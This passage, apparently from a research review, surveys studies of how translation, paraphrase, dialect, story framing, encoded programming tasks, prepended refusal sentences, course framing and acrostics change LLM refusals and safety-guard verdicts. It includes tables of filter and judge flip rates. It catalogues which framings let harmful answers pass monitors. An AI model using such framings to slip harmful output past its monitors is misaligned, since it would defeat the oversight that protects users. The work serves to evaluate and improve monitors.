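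Chance does not explain this. The researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five times, and none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe. When the form changed, the models also newly refused between 6% and 18% of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These rates are only roughly comparable with those for the harmful prompts, because the two sets cover different topics. The changes in both directions look more like the result of decisions that were never very firm than of a disguise defeating a safety mechanism.

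Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe answers in Chinese than in the original English (7.8% versus 14.9%), even though it refused fewer requests (59% versus 71%). Many of the extra replies in Chinese evidently contained nothing the judge considered useful for causing harm. The researchers cut every answer off at 256 tokens, which may have removed harmful details from some.

These results may be milder than the dramatic ones because the studies used different models, methods and languages. Zhou, Yao and colleagues point out that the early translation studies used older models and did not check whether the harmful intent had survived. Their own check found the intent intact in over 90% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures, but in only 82% of the indirect questions. The choice of language probably matters too. Chinese is a high-resource language, and GPT-4 complied with under 3% of the Chinese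 requests in the 2023 study by Yong and colleagues, so mild effects in Chinese do not contradict large ones in Zulu. Zhou, Yao and colleagues did not test verse or add an interpretive task, so their study does not refute the poetry and humanities results. It does undermine the general claim that any change of form makes models less safe.

### Separating the causes across languages

When a model gives a harmful answer in Swahili but not in English, the cause may be the model, the language, the request or a bad translation. A single success rate doesn't separate these causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tried to separate them in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats an exam result as depending on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the language models are the students,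 the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

The probability that model j responds safely to request i in language L is

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] )

where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability (0 becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%), and

- θⱼ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δⱼL is how much that changes in language L;
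- βᵢ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English;
- γL is the extra difficulty of language L for all models and requests;
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language;
- αᵢ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 1, θ = 3 and β = 1. The chance of a safe response in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If another language adds a general difficulty of 0.5 and this request is harder in it by a further 1, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. If the model were also safer in that language by 1.5, the chance would return to 88%.

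The data alone cannot show whether a language is harder overall or individual requests are harder in that language. If models do worse on most requests in Swahili, raising the estimated difficulty of Swahili would give much the same predictions as raising the difficulty of each request in Swahili. The researchers therefore chose the 40 requests with the most similar results across languages, held τ close to zero for those, and assumed that most other values of τ were small. The estimates of both kinds of difficulty depend partly on these assumptions.

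They applied the method to MultiJail, collecting ten responses per prompt from each of 61 configurations, about 1.9 million responses in all. Each configuration is one of 16 models with particular randomness settings. Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, including 16 of xAI's Grok, four of DeepSeek's model and two of Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. This difference was not simply due to Grok failing to understand Bengali. Only 2.2% of its responses across languages showed incomprehension, and correcting for this changed its unsafe rate by less than one percentage point.

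On another dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this time they included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok. The reversal is therefore not limited to MultiJail, although which models show it depends on the prompts. The 2023 rule that models are less safe in rarer languages no longer holds for all models.

Including τ, the term for particular combinations of request and language, improved the model's predictions on held-out data. Given a random pair of one safe and one unsafe outcome, the model ranked them correctly 94% of the time with τ and 89% without it. The largest values of τ tended to involve physical harms such as theft and weapons. Zhou, Yao and colleagues similarly found that, for other changes of form, much depends on which request is paired with which form, an effect hidden by averaging across requests.

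Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations accounted for some of the extreme cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers of three of the languages found noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they checked, even though native speakers had also produced them. They also examined 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme τ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution. When such a prompt gets a different response, the model may be reacting correctly to a different meaning.

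Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts were harmless or mostly harmless. The dataset also has no matched set of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The study therefore separates several reasons for unsafe answers but cannot show which models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Putting the monitors back

Unlike the other studies, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested jailbreaks against models and filters together. They ran ten kinds of jailbreak on seven answering models and passed the requests and answers through six filters, one at a time. Their test set paired 417 harmful requests with 417 harmless ones on matching topics. Nearly every jailbreak was detectable by at least one filter, and the researchers conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated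 how well such attacks work in practice.

Meta's PromptGuard, one of the six filters, also flagged every harmless request, so its detections are weak evidence for the "at least one filter" claim. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, gives the claim better support because it caught most of the attacks while flagging 14% of the harmless requests.

One type of jailbreak in the study encodes the request and presents it as a programming task. The table compares how often each filter flagged ordinary requests, these encoded requests, and GPT-4o's answers to them.

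| Filter | Harmless requests, plain | Harmful requests, plain | Harmful requests, encoded | GPT-4o's answers to the encoded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 5% | 77% | 10% | 59% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 96% | 39% | 85% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 100% | 51% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 0% | not tested |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

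GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 71% of the encoded requests, so a study of that model alone would have reported a serious failure. When o3 checked both the request and the answer, only 2% of cases got past it, compared with 41% for OpenAI's moderation service. Some of these cases may have been harmless, because Xin and colleagues count a case as passed even if the jailbreak failed and the answer was innocuous. Since 29% of the answers were not harmful, between 12% and 41% of requests got past the moderation service and led to a harmful answer.

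Llama Guard flagged far more exchanges when it read the answers (85%) than when it read the encoded requests (39%). Only 71% of the answers counted as harmful, so some of the flagged answers came from failed attacks.

Encoding harmful requests had opposite effects on GradSafe and InjecGuard. GradSafe, which examines how a language model's internal calculations would change if the model agreed to a request, caught 97% of the plain harmful requests but none of the encoded ones. InjecGuard, which is designed to detect attempts to manipulate a model, caught fewer than half of the plain harmful requests but all of the encoded ones. The harm in the two sets was the same, so InjecGuard's perfect score on encoded requests evidently came from tracking their surface form. This can still work well as a defence.

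The o3 results fit the argument by Wei and colleagues that a monitor should be as capable as the model it protects, but o3 took about 250 times as long per case as Llama Guard. The jailbreaks in the study were mostly designed to get past a model's refusals rather than a filter. An attacker who knew about the filter might choose different jailbreaks, so the detection rates are probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker.

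It is also unclear how much o3 was responding to meaning. It may have flagged the encoded requests merely because a request hidden inside a programming task looks suspicious. Xin and colleagues measured its 14% false positive rate on harmless requests in plain language and did not encode those requests as a control.

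## Does rewording a text in the same language change a monitor's verdict?

Rewording an answer seldom changes a guard model's verdict from safe to harmful, but it can change many verdicts from harmful to safe. Because the paraphrase is in plain language, a changed verdict suggests that the monitor relied on particular words or a particular way of speaking.

### How often paraphrases flip a verdict

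Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm tested three families of guard model in two sizes each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard scores an answer's safety from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or higher counts as safe. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small model, wrote the answers in response to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. The same model also wrote the paraphrases and filtered them imperfectly.

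The researchers sorted the answers into three bands by their original score. The table gives the percentage of answers in each band for which at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict. (The sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.)

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
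| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

At face value, rewording reverses half of the larger Llama Guard's confident "harmful" verdicts, but only one in 400 of its confident "safe" verdicts.

The 50% is the share of harmful answers with at least one paraphrase that flipped the verdict, not the chance that a given paraphrase gets a harmful answer through. With ten independent paraphrases, a chance of about 7% for each would produce a rate of about 50% (1 − 0.93¹⁰). Paraphrases of the same answer probably tend to flip together, in which case the chance for each one is higher than 7%.

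The unsafe band may also be tiny. Pinneri and Louizos do not report how many answers each band holds, but they give enough percentages to work out a minimum. The smallest set that fits all the figures for the larger Llama Guard has about 2,040 answers, with 18 in the unsafe band, where nine flipped, and about 2,020 in the safe band, where five flipped. The real set may be larger, but if it is this small, the underlying flip rate in the unsafe band could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters.

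Some of those flips may be improvements. When a guard scores most of a large set of answers as safe, the few lowest-scoring answers will include some whose wording happened to lower the score, and paraphrasing removes that wording. The flip rates compare a guard's verdicts before and after paraphrasing, not against correct labels, so they count corrected false alarms together with missed harm.

A set of refusals gives cleaner evidence, because the researchers checked it by hand and a refusal is safe whatever the request. The larger Llama Guard gave each of 19 rewordings of a refusal an average safety score of at least 0.96 across many prompts. But 12 of them, including a short, plain apology, scored more than 0.9 below the original refusal on at least one prompt. Rewording a refusal hardly ever changed this guard's score much, but it could move the score from almost certainly safe to almost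 certainly harmful.

### Training a guard to score paraphrases alike

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give every paraphrase of an answer the same score. The method needs no human labels:

1. Score all the paraphrases in a set with the guard as it stands.
2. Combine those scores into one target for the whole set, p̂.
3. Adjust a small number of added weights in the guard to shrink the average distance between the n scores and the target, (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.

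Much depends on how the paraphrases' scores are combined into a training target. Suppose five paraphrases get safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. The guard calls the first three unsafe, but the mean is 0.51, so training toward the mean would teach it to pass all five. In the experiments, averaging pushed scores toward "safe", and some guards ended up with no answers in the confidently unsafe band. Their verdicts flipped less often, but their accuracy fell slightly on BeaverTails, a benchmark of answers labelled by people. Using the median, which is 0.30 in the example above, also lowered accuracy.

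The researchers' own target depends on which way the scores spread. They convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and compare the distance from the median to the upper quartile with the distance to the lower quartile. If the scores stretch upward, as in the example, the target is the 25th percentile, or 0.20, so the few paraphrases that look unusually safe no longer raise the scores of the rest. If the scores stretch downward, the target is the 75th percentile, and if they are balanced, it is the 40th.

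This target is still based on the guard's existing scores, so a guard that is wrong about most of a set may learn to be wrong about all of it. Accuracy therefore has to be checked along with consistency. For example, the larger Llama Guard originally scored two versions of a demeaning remark about women and computer science at 0.94 and 0.90. After training, it scored them at 0.44 and 0.40. The two scores were equally close both times, but only the later ones mark the remark as unsafe. Average accuracy on BeaverTails across the six guards rose from 66.3% to 67.9%, so training for consistency did not reduce average accuracy there.

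The effect on flips is harder to judge. The study's main figure, a reduction of about 58%, weights the three bands equally, even though one band may hold a hundred times as many answers as another. Answers can also move between bands. Pinneri and Louizos show how much this matters using temperature scaling, a standard way to make a model's scores less extreme. This scaling cannot move a score across 0.5, so it changes no verdicts, yet it cut the larger ShieldGemma's average flip rate across the bands from 29.8% to 1.1%.

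Splitting the answers at 0.5 avoids that problem. Among answers that a guard first classified as unsafe, training lowered the flip rate in all six models, from 79% to 37% in the smaller Llama Guard but only from 59% to 50% in the larger one. Among answers first classified as safe, the rate rose in five of the six models, including from 0.54% to 1.59% in the larger Llama Guard. If the set had only about 2,040 answers, then 24 of them, or 1.2%, had a paraphrase that flipped the larger Llama Guard's verdict before training. After training, the overall share must have been at least 1.59%, because it lies between the rates for the two groups. Training may therefore have made flips more common overall for that guard, while making its unsafe verdicts somewhat more stable.

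Results were also mixed on four styles the training had not included: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Flips in the confidently unsafe band fell in all six guards, for example from 58% to 37% in the larger Llama Guard. Flips in the confidently safe band fell in three guards and rose in the other three. They rose from 6.5% to 10.0% in the larger Llama Guard, from 13.3% to 17.0% in the smaller one, and from 18.9% to 26.9% in the larger Granite Guardian.

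Even before training, these styles changed safe verdicts far more often than ordinary paraphrases did. The smaller Granite Guardian flipped on 49% of confidently safe answers, compared with 0.8% for ordinary rewording. However, some of these rewrites also changed the meaning. The larger Llama Guard scored a statement that people with mental disabilities should be kept away from society at 0.26. It scored the Shakespearean version at 0.94, but that version asks whether they should be kept apart, which is milder than saying they should be.

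### Reliance on keywords

One reason that wording matters is that some words appear much more often in the harmful half of a guard's training data than in the harmless half. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured the link between a word w and a label y with

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) ),

which is high when the word is common and its presence makes the label more likely. In WildGuard's training data, the five items most strongly linked to the "safe" label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmless prompts in that data tend to be questions, and harmful ones tend to be commands. A guard can therefore do well on similar data by noticing grammar.

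To test whether guards rely on keywords, Tasawong and colleagues made meaningless lists of words linked to the "harmful" label. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard wrongly flagged more of the lists as they grew longer. The researchers also added words linked to the "safe" label to 683 harmful prompts. With enough of these words, NemoGuard missed 135 prompts, compared with about 40 implied by its ordinary recall. WildGuard missed 20, up from about five. Both guards used the keywords, but WildGuard still caught 97% of the prompts, so it evidently didn't rely on keywords alone.

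Removing the keywords' influence did not solve the problem. The researchers shuffled the words of each prompt, which removes the sentence structure but keeps the vocabulary, and subtracted part of the guard's score for the shuffled version from its score for the original. When they discounted harm-linked words in full, WildGuard's precision (the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful) rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Discounting safe-linked words lowered precision and raised recall. Dangerous requests do use different vocabulary on average, so keywords are evidence of harm, and a guard that doesn't use them needs better evidence to replace them.

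These experiments used only prompts. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found a similar shortcut in how guards judge answers. WildGuard's training data contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful", so it has no examples of answers that refuse and then cause harm anyway. WildGuard originally flagged 67.4% of the harmful answers in the test. The researchers then put a refusal at the start of these answers and left the rest unchanged. With the most effective wording, WildGuard passed 37.7% of all the harmful answers after previously flagging them, which is more than half of those it had flagged. Three unrelated sentences, counted together, had this effect on only 0.7% of the answers.

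This shortcut depends on more than single words. A fragment of the sentence that expressed no refusal had no effect, and the effect grew as the refusal became more complete. WildGuard had apparently learned to recognise the meaning of a refusal and to treat it as evidence that the whole answer was harmless. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers were much less affected, missing about 5% of the harmful answers after a refusal and 4–5% after an unrelated sentence.

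Benchmarks can fail to reveal such shortcuts if they contain the same patterns as the training data. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that simple features of vocabulary and length were enough to separate honest records from attacks in a public sample of LinuxArena, a test of AI agents. A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a monitor's verdicts depend on what the agent was doing.

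### Dialect

Dialect is a natural source of rewording, since many people write in one without meaning to disguise anything. Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that widely used hate speech datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Classifiers trained on the data were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate as high as 46% from the same work. The labels were part of the problem, as annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably in.

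The same difficulty arises with single words, such as reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) note in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that the four classifiers in the original HateCheck study correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but nearly all harmless sentences with ordinary swearing. This is probably because swearing is common in harmless training text, whereas slurs there appear mostly in abuse. Sabadin and colleagues argue that a monitor that judges by vocabulary will flag the ordinary speech of some communities and miss harm phrased in ways it has not seen.

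Recent work still finds differences between dialects. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, gives text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English. We can infer little about verdicts from this ratio, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.018 would not cross any sensible threshold. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. These models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on text in African American English than on matched text in mainstream English.

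*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) is the most controlled of these tests. It used GPT-5.4 to put 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless requests for images into five English dialects, then ran three text filters on both versions. NSFW-T, a small open filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. But it flagged no more in Indian English than in standard English, and only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless requests in any dialect, but the share of harmful requests it caught fell from 30.0% in standard English to 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

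To test whether unfamiliar spelling alone confuses a filter, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard version until its numerical representation in another model had moved about as far as the dialect version's. The typos had almost no effect on how often NSFW-T flagged harmless requests, so its false alarms in Chicano English were a response to something more specific than unfamiliar spelling. The result for OpenAI's service is less clear. Typos alone lowered its recall by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for Jamaican English, and by 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 for African American English.

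No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect texts. The published examples contain slang that the originals lack, such as "tired as hell" for "exhausted", so the filters may have reacted partly to a model's exaggerated version of a dialect. The researchers translated everything back into standard English and found its toxicity and meaning almost unchanged. But that translation could have removed any slang that set off the filters.

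Kim and colleagues traced the false alarms to training data. When they retrained the type of model behind NSFW-T on standard English alone, its false positive rate in the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. When dialects made up just 1% of the data, the gap was about 0.1 points. The test probably overstates this improvement, because the training and test texts came from the same translator, and the harmless requests came from a different collection than the harmful ones. The model trained with a little dialect classified over 99.9% of the test texts correctly, which suggests that the two collections were easy to tell apart.

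### Why rewording barely affected agent guards

By contrast, an October 2026 study by Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that English rewording hardly affected step-level guards. They reworded users' requests in six ways, from typos to casual and wordy versions. Compared with changing only the spacing, rewording increased the share of verdicts that changed by at most 1.4 percentage points for general-purpose models. The increase was 3.5 points for the most affected guard, ShieldAgent, which its developers trained to judge agents.

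This is compatible with the finding of 50% because the two figures measure different things. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted each rewording separately, over all actions, and subtracted the noise floor. Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer if any paraphrase flipped it, did not subtract a noise floor, and reported the rate for a band that may contain fewer than 1% of answers. Across their whole set, the share of answers with any flip could be as low as the 1.2% calculated above. The studies also had no guard in common. Demirkiran and Ernstberger mostly tested newer general-purpose models, which may not have learned the same patterns that a guard model learns from its safety data.

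Counting methods cannot explain everything, since the agent guards' recall also held up. Only one guard lost recall under any English rewording, and it lost 1.3 points. The more important difference is probably which text changed. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the answer that the guard had to judge. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded only the request, not the agent's action. They did not test the equivalent of a paraphrased answer, which would be a different command with the same effect, such as another way to delete the same file.

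## Do tone, role-play, genre and layout change how a harmful answer is judged?

They can, but the effect depends heavily on the monitor. Some monitors stop flagging a harmful answer when it is rewritten as a story or opens with a polite refusal, while others are barely affected. Any study that uses a monitor to count harmful answers includes that monitor's errors in its count.

### Lists, news reports and stories

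Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of genre and layout in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 chatbot answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and told a language model to rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story while keeping the information. A human annotator then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and matched at least 99% of those labels in each style.

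The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each monitor missed. (The HarmBench classifier is a model that its developers trained to score HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.)

| Monitor | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

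Turning the answers into lists made almost no difference. Turning them into stories led three of the four monitors to miss more, though 50 answers are too few to be sure about all three. The HarmBench classifier's increase is probably not due to chance. Even if it had caught all six answers it originally missed and missed 18 it originally caught, the McNemar test would give a p-value of only 0.023. WildGuard's five extra misses could be due to chance, since the p-value would be 0.06 even if it had still missed every answer it originally missed.

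These three monitors also raised fewer false alarms on stories. The HarmBench classifier, for example, flagged 11 of the 50 harmless answers in their original form and 7 as stories. Part of the effect is therefore that these monitors flag stories less often, whether or not they are harmful. Llama Guard's false alarms rose slightly instead, from 6 to 9.

The stories may also have been somewhat less harmful than the originals. In one published example, ornate metaphors replace a plain list of methods. An answer that loses useful detail this way can still deserve the label "harmful", so a yes-or-no label cannot show whether the harm stayed the same.

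The HarmBench classifier did much better when the words of the answer stayed the same. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, presented unchanged harmful answers as dialogue from a novel, and the classifier missed only 1.5% of those it had flagged before. The two studies used different answers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the narrative prose affected the classifier rather than the fictional framing.

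Gao also tested three small chat models as judges, and the fictional frame flipped between 41% and 60% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. These models were already poor judges of the original answers, with recall of 65%, 17% and 6%. The weakest model's flip rate is based on only 16 correct verdicts.

### One sentence added to an unchanged answer

Zhou, Ye and colleagues also left the answers unchanged, but they measured each judge's noise floor. Their 600 answers, half harmful and half refusals, came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak results. They wrote nine short additions, six that make a harmful answer sound responsible and three that make a refusal sound dangerous.

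Eight judges graded the answers with and without the additions. One searches only for refusal phrases. Two use the same chat model, GPT-4o-mini, with different grading prompts. The rest are three other chat models and two guard models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The table shows, for five of the judges, the percentage of correct "unsafe" verdicts that each of the six responsible-sounding additions flipped.

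| Addition to a harmful answer | GPT-4o-mini, general prompt | GPT-4o-mini, content-only prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama Guard 4 | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer before it | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Ethical reflection before it | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Imitation of careful reasoning before it | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Moral warning after it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
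| Claim that it is for a university course | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 0.3 |
| Refusal before it | 19.9 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| *Noise floor* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Adding the refusal sentence flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct verdicts, and adding the course-framing sentence flipped 34 of Llama Guard's 277. These were the additions that affected each judge most, and each had much less effect on the other judge. None of the nine additions changed gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts by more than its noise floor, so a guard model can be steady under this kind of change.

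Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the judge would not solve the problem. With three runs, the refusal still flipped 18.2% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. Llama Guard was more consistent in its mistakes, and the course framing flipped 11.9% of its verdicts on all three runs.

The three additions to refusals flipped at most 2.3% of the language models' correct verdicts, but the keyword search marked every refusal unsafe when it began with a line promising the requested information.

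The general grading prompt already told GPT-4o-mini to judge content over tone, and warned that an answer is unsafe if it refuses and then supplies the details. A shorter prompt that asked only whether the answer contained specific, convincing and usable harmful content cut the flips from 19.9% to 1.7%.

This improvement did not come from making the judge stricter with everything. The published percentages imply that GPT-4o-mini passed roughly 260 of the 300 unaltered refusals with either prompt, and caught at least 286 of the 300 unaltered harmful answers with the shorter prompt. But the two prompts differ in length and wording as well as emphasis, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

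The sentence that fooled GPT-4o-mini also combines a refusal with a hypothetical frame, and Zhou, Ye and colleagues did not test the two separately. Gao's results suggest that a refusal is enough to fool some judges. A single refusing sentence, with no other framing, flipped between 39% and 88% of the three small chat models' correct verdicts but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's.

### Tone or a new claim?

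The refusal and the course framing contain claims that a judge might reasonably weigh, while most of the other additions change only the tone. Across all nine additions, Zhou, Ye and colleagues found that those changing only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard's. Those containing a claim flipped 6.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% for Llama Guard.

For GPT-4o-mini, the contrast between tonal and claim-making additions depends on one sentence, the refusal. The other claim-making additions flipped only about 1.2% of its verdicts on average, less than the tonal ones did, so the distinction between tone and claim does not explain its errors well. The claims would not justify those errors either, because the harmful details were still in the text and the grading prompt was about those details.

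Tone alone has small effects, and their direction is not always clear. The ethical reflection led GPT-4o-mini to pass 14 harmful answers it had caught and to catch 5 it had missed. Those 19 changed verdicts are more than its noise floor would explain, but the McNemar test does not establish a shift toward leniency.

Tone can also make a monitor stricter. When harmful answers ended with a warning that the information was dangerous but were otherwise unchanged, Llama Guard caught 16 of the 23 it had previously missed and still caught all the others. This raised its recall from 92% to 98%.

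Both vulnerable judges made most of their errors on prose. The refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on disinformation, and the course framing flipped 33% of Llama Guard's. Neither judge changed a verdict on malware and hacking, although GPT-4o-mini judged only 17 such answers. Zhou, Ye and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence is harder to spot in prose than in code. Alternatively, working code may leave less doubt about whether an answer is harmful.

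When the harm is subtle, it is hard even to measure how consistent a judge is. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models as judges of answers to 300 questions, many of them requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance. They made ten versions of each answer, varying its formality, length, structure and strength of endorsement. The judges nearly always gave all versions of an answer the same safety verdict.

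But agreement was much lower after a correction for chance, because most answers received the same label. A judge that randomly labels 98% of answers safe will give both answers the same label in 96% of pairs. Some of the edits may have changed the correct verdict, since strongly endorsing a risky investment is worse than mentioning it as an option.

### Role-play and acrostics in Chinese

The largest of these tests is C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Who Judges the Judges?* They wrote 538 risky questions and statements based on an internal safety policy, then applied 21 transformations, including role-play, translation, encoding and unusual output formats. Four chat models answered every version, which produced 37,660 records. Seven guard models then judged each answer together with its request.

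Three large language models labelled the answers, a fourth resolved their disagreements, and human experts checked samples. The table covers the answers to transformed requests, except answers whose correct label was disputed. The last column is recall minus the false positive rate, so a guard that guesses at random scores zero.

| Guard model | Recall | False positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
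| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% | 51.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, counting "disputed" as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% | 45.2 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% | 39.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, counting "disputed" as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% | 38.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% | 35.0 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% | 20.0 |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% | 20.0 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% | −25.4 |

These false positives are safe answers to risky requests, so the rates do not show how often the guards would interrupt ordinary conversations. The table also cannot show how much each transformation reduced recall. Only 39 of the 2,152 answers to untransformed requests were unsafe, too few for a good baseline, and each transformed request received a new answer.

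PolyGuard was worse than random guessing because it flagged a larger share of the safe answers than of the unsafe ones. On three of the role-play templates, it flagged about 99% or more of the safe answers, so its high recall on those templates is not evidence that it recognised the harm.

The mix of requests helps explain how a guard can do worse than chance. Ten of the transformations are role-play or instruction templates, which the four chat models mostly resisted. Answers to these templates make up 67% of the safe answers but only 37% of the unsafe ones. A guard that flagged all of them and nothing else would have a recall of 37% and a false positive rate of 67%, close to PolyGuard's results.

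PolyGuard also flagged many safe answers to plain risky questions, probably because it was reacting to dangerous-looking requests regardless of what the answers contained. The early guard that Lenin and colleagues tested on matched pairs had a similar fault.

Acrostics had the opposite effect. In an acrostic, the first characters of successive lines spell a hidden message. In one transformation, the chat model had to write lines that spell out a risky phrase, and the seven guards caught between 0.7% and 13.8% of the unsafe answers. In another, it had to extract a hidden phrase from a text, and the guards caught between 1.3% and 26.4%.

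These two transformations produced about a quarter of all the unsafe answers, so they lower every guard's overall recall. The published ranges imply that YuFeng-XGuard caught between 77% and 84% of the other unsafe answers, compared with 63.5% overall. The guards would have scored considerably higher on a benchmark with fewer acrostics.

An unusual form can also make guards too strict. When a request was split into numbered fragments that the chat model had to reassemble, the median guard flagged 42% of the safe answers.

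### Errors or disagreements about policy?

Yang and colleagues suggest that acrostics break up the patterns that guards detect by spreading harmful words across the starts of lines, but they acknowledge that their experiment does not isolate this cause. The explanation fits the task of writing an acrostic better than the task of extracting a phrase from one. In the extraction task, the chat model's answer would normally state the phrase outright, yet the guards missed at least 74% of the unsafe answers.

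A guard may judge a short phrase harmless because it cannot identify the question that the phrase answers. The models and experts who labelled C-SafeQA could identify it because they were given the part of the policy that each request was meant to test. The guards were given only the request and the answer, and applied their own policies.

Those policies may differ from the benchmark's. In one published case, a user asks a chat model to translate a French sentence into Chinese. The sentence praises smoking and dismisses talk of its dangers, and the model translates it accurately. C-SafeQA labels the translation unsafe because it repeats a harmful message without a warning. MD-Judge also classified it as unsafe, but YuFeng-XGuard classified it as safe. Yang and colleagues present YuFeng-XGuard's verdict as a failure to look past the translation task to the meaning.

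Another explanation is that YuFeng-XGuard interpreted the sentence correctly but does not prohibit praise of smoking. It might have passed the same sentence if a chat model had written it directly in Chinese. In the two-step scheme of Alloula and colleagues, the guard and the benchmark could identify the same content in the text but apply different rules to it.

Such disagreement is possible for many of the unsafe answers. Yang and colleagues also rated how much practical help each answer gave, and between 35% and 62% of the unsafe answers, depending on the chat model, fell below their medium level. A guard designed to stop dangerous assistance could let many of these through and still be working as designed.

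However, policy differences are unlikely to explain the whole acrostic result. Outside the acrostics, YuFeng-XGuard flagged at least 77% of the answers labelled "unsafe". The requests for those answers were built from the same policy, so its rules cannot be very far from the benchmark's. Yet it flagged at most 26% of the unsafe acrostics. Something about the acrostics must have made them harder to flag, whether the hidden message or the shortness of the phrase.

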